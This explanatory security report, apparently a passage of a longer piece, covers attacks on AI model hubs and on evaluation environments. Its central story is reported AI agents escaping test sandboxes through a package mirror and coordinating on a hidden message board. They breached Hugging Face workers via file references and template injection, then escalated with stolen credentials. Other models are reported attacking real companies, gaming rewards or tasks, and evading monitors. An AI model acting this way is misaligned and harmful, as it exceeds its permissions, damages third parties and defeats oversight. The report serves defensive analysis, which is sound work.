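Ali and Case also scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield identified 41 as malicious, but the study describes only two of them as real-world malware. One gave a remote operator control of the user's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

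The remaining 39 met the study's definition by, for example, starting another program or opening an outside connection when someone loaded or ran them. Demonstrations also do these things. One file ran an ordinary system command that creates an empty file, and the team added this behaviour to its list of malicious patterns. Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, again including two that they call real-world malware. In total, they give that label to four of the 146 malicious models, or about 3%.

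The standard test files have the same problem. Of the 37 malicious files that ModelShield missed in the PickleBall collection, 23 ran successfully but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Their makers apparently wanted to show that a model file could run code. Ignoring such a file is a failure if the scanner is meant to find every file that runs unexpected code, but not if it is meant to find attacks. Most of ModelShield's 44% miss rate comes from this difference in definition. The other missed files include attacks on Windows, files that needed missing software, broken files, and one file that both teams judged benign.

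To look for attacks ModelShield might have missed, Ali and Case ran the four other scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together, the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. Only 1.4% of the flags were correct, below the 5% in the earlier invented example. ModelShield had found five of the eight. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, the 105,000 uploads contained about 66 malicious models instead of 41, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on only eight models.

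An earlier survey also found few malicious models. According to Ali and Case, researchers using a system called MalHug reported 91 among more than 705,000 in 2024. The two studies used different methods and definitions, so their totals cannot show whether attacks have become more common.

### The repository that impersonated OpenAI

Scanning model files does not cover an attack that persuades the user to run something else. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon after, an account called Open-OSS published a repository with the same name and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

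The copy differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The harmful program was not in the repository. The script retrieved its instructions from a public website, so the attacker could change them without editing any file that Hugging Face had scanned.

The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names following one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, and concluded that the figures were almost certainly inflated. The number of real victims is therefore unknown. HiddenLayer reported the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same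 script, which had been on the hub under another account since 24 April.

Attackers have copied well-known names before. *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models* describes a model that impersonated the genetics company 23andMe and contained code that searched for cloud passwords. It was downloaded thousands of times before it was removed. Hugging Face has verified the profiles of major companies since 2022, which lets a careful user recognise the real OpenAI account but does not stop someone else from publishing under a similar name. Popularity was misleading in the Privacy Filter case, because the attacker appears to have faked it.

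### Checking where a file came from

Provenance gives users better evidence than a name or a download count. The simplest form is a digest published somewhere other than the hub, which users can compare with the digest of the file they downloaded. But an attacker who can change both the file and the published digest can make them match.

A digital signature removes this weakness as long as the publisher keeps the private signing key secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the package with its digest and carries one signature over the whole list. The package can include datasets, so a benchmark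 maker could also use the standard.

Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to a verified identity, such as a company's release account. It also records the signature in a public log, where the company can spot signatures somebody else made in its name.

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a benchmark with three files: a list of tasks, a vulnerable program and a working exploit. An evaluator who downloads it makes four checks:

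1. The signature matches the list of files and digests.
2. The certificate names the laboratory's release account. The evaluator has to learn this name from a trustworthy source, such as the laboratory's website, because an impostor could put any name in the repository.
3. The digest of each downloaded file matches the one in the list.
4. The folder contains no files that are missing from the list.

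The table shows what happens in five cases.

| What happened to the benchmark | Signature | Identity | Files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | Correct | Match | Accept |
| An intruder replaces the vulnerable program | Valid | Correct | One differs | Reject |
| The intruder also changes its digest in the list | Invalid | Correct | Match | Reject |
| An impostor alters the benchmark and signs it | Valid | Wrong | Match | Reject |
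| The laboratory signs a file with hidden malware | Valid | Correct | Match | Accept |

In the fourth case, the impostor's signature is mathematically valid, so an evaluator who checks only that the signature is valid would accept the package. The second check, comparing the signer with the expected one, would expose the impostor. It would also have exposed the false Privacy Filter, if OpenAI had signed the original and users had known to check.

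In the last case, the check accepts malware because the signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. Like a matching digest, it does not show that the files are safe. Hugging Face similarly warns that a signed upload to its hub guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

A build attestation, which is a signed statement from the system that produced a file, provides a fuller history. Under SLSA, a widely used framework, it records which system built the file, the instructions and settings it used, and the digests of the file's components, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An evaluator can then confirm that a benchmark's container image came from the published source code. A pipeline that required a valid attestation from the benchmark's maker would have rejected the false CyberGym image that agents planted in OpenAI's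 package mirror, unless the agents had also been able to tamper with the check.

Few users get this protection automatically. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with the OpenSSF standard, but people who deploy them have to set up signature verification themselves, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Many users run a quantised model, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Quantising changes the files, so the original signature no longer covers them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Whoever makes the quantised version can sign it, but users then have to trust that person as well as the original developer.

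### Hosting dangerous files for research

A hub that has identified a real exploit or malware sample can block it, label it or restrict access to it. The choice affects security researchers, who need such files to test their defences. PickleBall collected some of its malicious models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's documentation also links to a public repository of files that set off its scanners, so that users can see what a warning looks like.

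**Blocking** protects people who ignore warnings, as well as software that doesn't process them. It is the right response to a confirmed attack such as the false Privacy Filter. But if a hub blocked every file that a scanner flagged, most of the files it removed would be legitimate. In Ali and Case's sample of 10,000 models, this policy would have removed 557 harmless models and eight malicious ones, or about 70 harmless models for each malicious one. It would also remove most security benchmarks and the real samples that researchers use to test scanners. A hub that deletes a confirmed attack can reduce the loss of samples by keeping a copy for vetted researchers.

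**Labelling** a file barely hinders research, since anyone can still download it. But the present labels combine very different findings. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may call a model dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, and vice versa. Labels would be more useful if they distinguished between files that can run code, published exploits and confirmed attacks. Publishers also need a way to correct mistakes. Palo Alto Networks, which offers a public database of scan results for Hugging Face models, lets users dispute a finding.

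**Gating** suits working exploits and live malware, which have legitimate uses but could do immediate harm if misused. The publisher has to review each access request, and students or independent researchers without a known institution may find it harder to get approval. Gating also complicates automated tests, because the pipeline needs an access token to fetch the files, and an intruder who steals the token can fetch them too. An attacker who wants victims will leave the repository open, so gating cannot replace scanning.

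Given these drawbacks, gating is better suited to working exploits and malware samples, and labels to vulnerable programs and harmless demonstrations. Labels should be readable by software as well as people, so that downloads of flagged files fail unless the user explicitly accepts the risk. Hugging Face has taken a similar step in its software for running language models, which since version 2.0 has converted pickle files automatically only if the operator switches on an option to trust remote code. Researchers can still use the files, but someone who downloads one by mistake gets an error and their computer is not infected.

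## How an uploaded dataset can compromise the servers that process it

A malicious dataset can endanger the hub itself, whereas a malicious model file mainly endangers whoever loads it, usually on their own computer. A worker process on the hub's servers opens the dataset and follows instructions that the uploader wrote. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers this way in July, and they could go much further because the workers had far more access than they needed to build previews.

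### From upload to preview

Suppose a researcher uploads 50,000 film reviews, split into a training file and a test file, with a short configuration file. A dataset worker reads the configuration, fetches the files, parses them (works out where each review begins and ends) and builds a preview of the first rows, just as it would for an attacker's upload.

The worker reads the configuration to identify each file and its format. For datasets that need more preparation than a configuration can describe, Hugging Face's datasets library used to let publishers supply a loading script, a small program that fetches and arranges the data. A server that runs loading scripts is meant to run the uploader's code, so an attacker can run malicious code on it without finding a flaw.

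Templates can create the same danger less obviously. A template is text with placeholders that software fills in, so a publisher can write one pattern instead of thousands of file addresses. Many template engines also evaluate expressions inside the placeholders, much as a spreadsheet evaluates formulas. If the server doesn't limit those expressions, an uploader can write one that runs code on the server, a weakness called template injection.

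When the worker fetches the files, an attacker can direct it to an internal service that outsiders cannot reach, an attack called server-side request forgery. The usual defence is an allowlist of approved addresses. But an allowlist written for web addresses may not cover paths to files on the worker's own disk, since opening a local file involves no web request.

Parsing is also a risk because some formats let one file refer to data stored in another. HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, allows this so that researchers can keep bulky measurements in separate files. A worker that follows such a reference without checking it will open any file it has permission to read. Parsers can also have memory errors, in which a malformed file makes the program return whatever lies next to the data in memory. OpenAI reports that its agents found a weakness of this kind at Hugging Face too.

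The worker then treats whatever it has read as the dataset's first rows and returns them to anyone who requests the preview, including the attacker. The same weakness might have revealed nothing on a server that kept its output private.

In *下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式*, the blogger ryanvale (2026) recommends asking four questions about every step: who supplied the code, which worker runs it, which files and identities it can read, and which network destinations it can reach. These questions are more useful than asking whether a dataset is in a safe format, because software that reads a harmless table of film reviews may also accept templates and file references.

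### Two descriptions of the July entry

Hugging Face said in its notice of 16 July that the malicious dataset had run code in two ways, through a "remote-code dataset loader" and through a template injection in a dataset configuration. The first puzzled Willison, because version 4.0.0 of the datasets library had dropped loading scripts. He thought the workers were most likely using an older version.

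The technical timeline of 27 July gave a different account. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the agents first used an HDF5 reference to make a worker return the contents of local files, then used a template injection to run code. Both attacks went through the same configuration-driven loader, which may be why the first notice described a loader that ran remote code. The security company Elastic also treats the timeline as a clarification of the notice.

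OpenAI's report supports the later version. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent that had not run any commands on the worker requested the preview of a dataset it had uploaded, and the worker returned its own configuration, including production credentials. Other agents had the credentials 26 minutes later, through the message board in OpenAI's package mirror. The first command ran on a worker at 16:07, about eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure.

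A team running a similar service that relied on the first notice might have removed loading scripts and restricted templates but left its workers open to the file reading that gave the agents their first credentials.

According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the agents had earlier pointed a worker at an internal cloud address, but the datasets library's allowlist rejected it. The local file reference succeeded because the allowlist did not cover it. Once the agents could run code on a worker, they contacted the same internal address directly. The allowlist had worked as designed, but it applied only to requests made through the library.

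Hugging Face may have had a chance to close the template weakness earlier. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, an analysis of files left on the hub, states that researchers had reported such vulnerabilities through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and that Hugging Face had only partly fixed them. The analysis gives no details of those reports, so it is hard to tell whether a complete fix would have covered the code the agents used. It also found a human researcher's template-injection experiments on the hub and suggests that the agents might have learned from them, but it does not estimate how likely this is.

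### How access spread from a worker

The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, but the number mattered less than what each worker could reach. The workers handled the same kinds of upload with the same software, so a dataset that compromised one could compromise others.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) retells Hugging Face's timeline hour by hour. The table below combines its times for the evening of 11 July with OpenAI's times for the two entries.

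| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | Production credentials | Secrets stored where the worker could read them |
| 16:07 | Ability to run code on a worker | Templates evaluated as code |
| 19:53 | Full control of machines in the cluster | Permission to create highly privileged pods |
| 19:59 | Access to an internal database | A fixed password in the worker's settings |
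| 20:23 | 136 production keys | One secret store that held all of them |
| 21:23 | Entry to the company's private network | A reusable network key among the 136 |
| 22:43 | Administrator rights across clusters | A shared service account with excessive rights |

The first credentials came from environment variables, which are settings a server passes to a program when it starts. Developers often put passwords and tokens there because every program can read them easily. Hatagale points out that any program the worker starts also inherits them. Anyone who could read the worker's files could therefore read its secrets.

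The worker could also get credentials from the cloud provider. Cloud machines can query a metadata service, an internal address that returns details about the machine and temporary credentials for its assigned role. This was the address the allowlist had blocked. With these credentials, the agents could identify themselves to the cluster as the machine running the worker.

One agent running GPT-5.6 obtained the temporary credentials and could read information about its own machine and worker, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got further by using the machine's identity to request tokens for other service accounts (accounts used by software rather than people). A storage component's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and Hatagale reports that no policy rejected pods with full access to the underlying machine.

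OpenAI confirmed that the agents gained full control of at least one machine, while Intelliway and Hatagale, both following Hugging Face's timeline, put the number at eleven. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), based on files the agents left in two public repositories, found that the agents had gained full control of a host by three independent routes, so fixing any one would have left the other two open.

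The most damaging mistake involved a connector that gave staff and software access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had used one credential for the connector across several clusters and had mistakenly placed its account in a group with unrestricted administrator rights. noze calls this a provisioning error and considers it more useful to the agents than any of the unknown software flaws they exploited.

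Accounts differ on how much access the connector gave the agents. Hatagale writes that the agents held administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that they listed about 54 possible destinations, gained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster, and created pods in two other connected clusters. OpenAI's account may be narrower because it describes what the agents did with the credential, while Hatagale describes what the credential allowed.

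The agents also found a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to prove that tokens were genuine. A stolen token gives an intruder the access of one user or service until it expires or someone revokes it. With the signing key, the agents could keep making new valid tokens. On 12 July they used a forged token to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account.

Some limits on the agents' access held. According to Intelliway, the agents spent several hours on 12 July trying to reach managed databases with cloud credentials. Hatagale adds that the cloud provider's permission rules denied every real change they attempted there. The agents read the internal database behind the dataset service but did not write to it, and noze reports that network records rule out a bulk copy. These limits did not depend on anyone recognising an attack, because the accounts lacked permission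 for what the agents tried.

### Tokens that users had exposed

Before the agents compromised a worker, they could already access the hub as some of its users. One agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on 10 July, checked that the accounts could write to the hub, then posted the tokens on the message board for other agents to use.

Agents had used exposed tokens in unrelated training runs two months earlier. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file tried a Hugging Face token that was already publicly exposed. On 26 May, agents found six more, used them to create a repository and set up an application on Spaces that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that these incidents were connected to the July intrusion, but they showed that agents would use other people's tokens if they found them.

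A staff token can be more useful to an intruder than an ordinary user's token. *Further public evidence* reports that the agents used a compromised Hugging Face staff token to store output in a public dataset belonging to HuggingChat, one of the company's accounts. The paper's researchers also found keys that were still publicly exposed and worked with Hugging Face to remove them.

Publishers can reduce the harm from an exposed token by using short-lived tokens that are read-only or can write to only one repository. The hub can help by disabling an exposed token as soon as a scan confirms it is valid, instead of only emailing the owner. This may break the owner's software without warning, but anyone who finds an exposed token with write access can change the owner's files. But revoking the 14 tokens would probably not have kept malicious datasets away from the workers, because anyone can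 register an account and upload a dataset.

### Defences for each link

Hugging Face said in its notice that it had closed the entry paths, replaced credentials and tightened its cluster controls. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) lists these changes in more detail, based on Hugging Face's later account. The table compares these changes with the defences that address each weakness.

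| Weakness | Defence | Change that Hugging Face reports |
|---|---|---|
| Templates run code | Treat every uploaded field as plain data | Removed template evaluation from dataset configurations |
| Files refer to other files | Open only files that belong to the upload | No specific change in either list |
| Workers share an operating system | Run each job in a disposable virtual machine | No specific change in either list |
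| Workers hold long-lasting secrets | Issue short-lived credentials to each service | Replaced credentials and extended the use of workload identity |
| Workers can reach the metadata service | Block it at the network level | Blocked it for all pods |
| Clusters share an administrator credential | Give each cluster its own limited credential | Separated the clusters and their credentials |
| Workers can obtain a signing key | Keep the key in a service that never releases it | Replaced the signing keys |
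| Accounts can create privileged pods | Reject such pods automatically | Introduced stricter admission controls |

These are the company's own statements about its systems, and most of the detail comes second-hand. They cover most of the credential failures but are less specific about isolating the worker and restricting which files it may open.

The safest way to parse a dataset is to read it without executing anything the uploader wrote. The worker should treat template expressions in a configuration as ordinary text, accept only numbers in numeric fields, and resolve every file reference to its actual location, refusing any outside the upload. Publishers who depend on scripts would have to convert their data before uploading it. This is inconvenient for unusual datasets, but it moves the risk from the hub's servers to the publisher's computer.

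Even a parser that runs no uploaded code may contain an undiscovered flaw, so the worker also needs isolation. Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits it can escape to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk and untrusted model code. ryanvale recommends starting each job from a read-only image, giving it only the directories it needs and deleting the whole environment afterwards.

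Code can also escape from a virtual machine. In tests reported by InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), agents escaped ordinary virtual machines by exploiting kernel flaws. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines with few built-in features, contained the agents better but still had vulnerabilities. A hub that uses virtual machines therefore has to keep them small and patch them quickly.

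Stronger isolation would not have been enough in July, because the agents relied heavily on valid credentials. If Hugging Face had run the same worker in a virtual machine with the same secrets and network access, the file-reading attack would still have disclosed the credentials. A preview job should need little more than permission to read one dataset and return its first rows.

Workload identity helps limit those permissions. The platform verifies which service is running and issues it a temporary credential for a particular task, instead of storing a password in the worker's settings. A stolen credential then expires without anyone having to find and revoke it. In the agents' files, HiddenLayer found a temporary cloud credential and a database credential with no expiry date.

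A temporary credential's lifetime has to suit the speed of the attack. This one was valid for just over six hours, from 18:01 to 00:13, and every step from 19:53 onwards in the timetable above took place within that period. A six-hour expiry limits how long a forgotten credential remains dangerous, but it would not have interrupted these agents. Narrow permissions matter more against an intruder who uses a stolen credential immediately.

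Tailscale, which makes the private-network software that Hugging Face uses, proposes two ways to keep long-lasting keys away from workers. A secure store can hold the key and issue only temporary credentials. Alternatively, a proxy (an intermediary server) can add the credential to a worker's request before forwarding it, so the key never reaches the worker. Tailscale sells a proxy of this kind. An intruder who compromises a worker cannot copy the key from it but can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy has to limit what each worker may request.

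Blocking the metadata service removes another source of credentials. The block has to be in the network, because code running on the worker can bypass any rule in the dataset software. It also requires extending workload identity to services that relied on the machine's identity.

Restricting other outgoing traffic is harder. ryanvale suggests blocking all destinations by default and allowing only those a job needs. But the agents controlled the compromised workers through Hugging Face. A program on each worker checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. A rule that allowed workers to contact only the hub would have let this traffic through. The hub would also have to stop each worker from reading unrelated datasets and from publishing files.

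Hatagale recommends keeping signing keys in a key management service or a hardware device that signs tokens on request but never reveals the key. Only the system that issues tokens should have permission to request signatures, since a worker with that permission could still get false tokens signed. Using a separate key for each service would also limit the damage if one leaked. Hugging Face has added a check that flags tokens used from unexpected places, which could expose a forged token even when its signature is valid.

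Admission controls check each request to create a pod and reject those that break the cluster's rules. A rule against pods with full access to the host would have blocked the method that gave the agents control of further machines. It would not stop an ordinary pod whose service account can read the cluster's secrets, because the pod breaks no rule. Hatagale advises checking for such accounts separately.

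## Keeping evaluation runs inside their test environment

A hub can limit what a malicious dataset reaches, but it cannot control the test that sends it. OpenAI was responsible for keeping its agents inside their test environment, and the agents got out three days before a Hugging Face worker opened their dataset.

### One container per run, one mirror for many

Each run on OpenAI's research platform had its own container, but OpenAI set the network rules separately, so they could differ between workloads. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access. Others could view web pages through a cache that applied central rules. Runs that needed extra software got it from the package mirror.

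When a run requests a package, the mirror returns its stored copy if it has one. Otherwise it downloads the package from a public repository, stores it and passes it on. The container never contacts the public internet directly, but a run that can make the mirror fetch something other than a package has an indirect route out.

Blocking a container's direct internet access does not stop an agent from getting out through a mirror the container is allowed to use. On 9 July, OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out by exploiting a weakness in the mirror.

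The mirror also connected the runs to one another. Wijk and colleagues report that it does not separate different users' activity, so agents could see what other runs were installing before any agent had left a message. Agents needed only the permissions for installing software to leave a message on the July board.

Shared passwords weakened the separation further. Suppose 1,000 runs log in to a mirror as the same user. The mirror cannot tell them apart, so it cannot give each run a private storage area or stop one from reading another's files. If one run finds a way to gain administrator rights with the password, the others can do the same. An investigator who finds a suspicious request in the log has 1,000 possible sources, and cancelling the password cuts off every run.

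### Why agents tried to get out

Many of the agents that attacked the mirror had tasks they could not complete by permitted means. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not access. It kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked the mirror, one of the few services it could reach, but the attack failed.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that in May OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that should have been impossible in the test environment. OpenAI's technical report says the company did not intend to create such tasks, and attributes them to unstable infrastructure and configuration errors that are hard to eliminate in very large training runs.

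ExploitGym had a similar problem because some of its vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests make up 22% of the benchmark, but they account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

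Participation also rose with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model can think before it answers. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability, so it let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow.

These figures do not show how much of the effect came from the tasks being impossible, because agents that keep failing also have more time to find the board than agents that can stop after solving their task. Most agents with a never-solved task probably did not use the board. Only about 1,200 agents used it, whereas about 4,400 would have had such a task if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (the low end of "tens of thousands") and spread them evenly over the benchmark.

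OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. Most of these agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to set a particular time on a post on a test social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the July attack.

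Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment tested whether the model would attempt attacks rather than whether it could carry them out.

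### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all confirmed incidents in which their models attacked real systems. All four had used Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. The models did not have to break out of Irregular's test environment, because it had an internet connection that should have been closed.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found three incidents (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each test asked Claude to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

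In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It found a real company with the same name online, broke in and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, an internal research model could not reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

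In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the security company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package.

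In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and was the earliest known. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and it identified them only in August, about seven months after the break-in. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

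Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

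OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for the same site. Irregular had not identified any effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way.

Meta confirmed its case the next day. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape. Meta gave little detail about the damage, but The Information's sources said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the other company's internal environment. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During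 Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta planned to publish more once it had established the facts.

Google's incidents happened in May, but the company confirmed them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had guessed credentials for three websites it thought were part of the test, and had stopped each time. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which quotes her statement from The Verge, adds that Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and did not consider it misalignment.

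In the Journal's slightly different account, summarised by Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Stopping limited the harm, but Gemini had already entered systems without their owners' permission.

Irregular said it notified all the affected developers in late July. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Anthropic similarly described a misunderstanding with its partner. Either side could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test began.

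### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in July, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

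In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to persuade a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's sandboxes were virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out of them.

Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, which AISI thinks may have encouraged the misconduct. However, agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Fixing impossible tasks would therefore remove one source of pressure but would not make an open internet connection safe.

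### What each defence would have stopped

The table compares seven defences against the July escape at OpenAI and the mistaken connections in Irregular's tests.

| Defence | Effect on the OpenAI escape | Effect on the mistaken connections | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandbox | Protects the host but leaves the mirror reachable | None | More computing power and slower starts |
| Two independent network layers | Stop the escape if they also cover the mirror | Stop them if one layer is set correctly | More work to approve legitimate connections |
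| Frozen package snapshot | Removes the mirror's route to the internet | None | Software outside the snapshot is unavailable |
| One identity per run | Helps to separate and trace runs | Helps to trace a run | More credentials to manage |
| Tripwires | Can reveal probing before an escape | Can reveal an unexpected connection | False alarms |
| Screening out impossible tasks | Removes a major reason to search for a way out | Catches targets that are offline | May remove hard but solvable tasks |
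| Tested shutdown switch | Limits the attack once staff notice it | Limits the attack once staff notice it | Interrupts legitimate runs |

**Virtual machines** protect the computer that hosts a test better than containers do, but they do not control which services the test may contact. They would have made some of the later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure harder, including one on 19 July in which agents used a known operating system flaw to get from a container to its host. In AISI's case, virtual machines did not prevent the harm because the agents did all of it through a connection that the machines allowed.

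Two layers of network controls protect against mistakes as well as attacks. OpenAI is placing one set around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, so one error was enough to give Claude internet access. A second layer, managed separately and closed by default, would have blocked the connection.

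At OpenAI, a second layer around only the container would have changed little, because the mirror had its own internet access. The outer controls have to cover every service a run can reach and be beyond the agents' control. On 19 July, agents with administrator rights created new entry points from the internet into OpenAI's cloud environment, which could have exposed part of its internal infrastructure.

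A frozen package snapshot is a fixed collection of software that the evaluator prepares before a test. The server that holds it never has to fetch anything new, so it needs no internet connection. If runs can only read from the server, they also cannot use it to exchange messages. With this setup, the agents would have had to find another way out, such as the web cache that some OpenAI workloads could use.

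With a software snapshot, an agent cannot install a tool that the evaluator did not foresee. This lowers its score if a real attacker would have downloaded the tool, and may make the task impossible. Evaluators therefore need to test each task with the snapshot in place. They also need to replace the snapshot regularly, since old software accumulates known flaws.

**Giving each run its own identity** lets the mirror record which run made each request and lets responders cut off one run without stopping the others. The mirror can then also give each run separate storage, but someone has to configure this. OpenAI removed the shared password from new runs in early July, but agents soon had another message board.

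**Tripwires** are decoys, such as a false password or a server that no legitimate program needs to contact. Any use of one triggers an alarm, which is easier to interpret than an alarm about ordinary network traffic. Security tests reward agents for finding passwords and servers, so evaluators have to place the decoys clearly outside the permitted target. The alarm does not stop the activity unless the system also blocks the action or ends the run.

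Anthropic has built a monitor that examines each action before it takes effect. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the first three incidents. Another monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning after a run, missed the PyPI attack because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Network records would have been more reliable evidence of whether the systems were real.

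**Screening out impossible tasks** is straightforward when something is missing or broken. An evaluator can check that the target is online, the files are present and a known solution works. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. At least two of its incidents began when Claude had trouble reaching the intended target, so checking the target before each run might have prevented them.

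ExploitGym is harder to screen because nobody knows whether some of its flaws are exploitable. Removing all 198 never-solved tasks would also remove any that a future model could solve, which would be especially useful for measuring progress. Evaluators could instead run the doubtful tasks separately, with shorter time limits and stricter isolation. They could also let an agent report that it has found no permitted solution and end the run. Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, so a working way to end the run might have prevented this.

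**A shutdown switch** has to reach every copy of the model and every run of the test. OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym across its systems on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. AISI, which had only 122 runs to stop, ended them all and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert.

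OpenAI is building tools that can stop tests by model, task or type of workload. It also plans to stop a test automatically if the staff on call do not respond. Regular drills would show whether these tools can stop every run and how long that takes. The tools also depend on staff deciding to use them, and in June OpenAI's responders let the ExploitGym run continue.

### The cost in realism and speed

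Blocking the internet makes a security test less realistic, since human attackers search for information and download tools. AISI staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also building finer network controls for its security exercises.

A list of approved websites would not be enough, because AISI's agent attacked the software project through GitHub, a site that many agents need for tools and documentation. An evaluator could allow downloads from GitHub but block logins and uploads, which would have stopped the agent from submitting its malicious code. Copying the necessary pages into the test environment is safer, but it takes longer and leaves out anything the evaluator did not think to copy.

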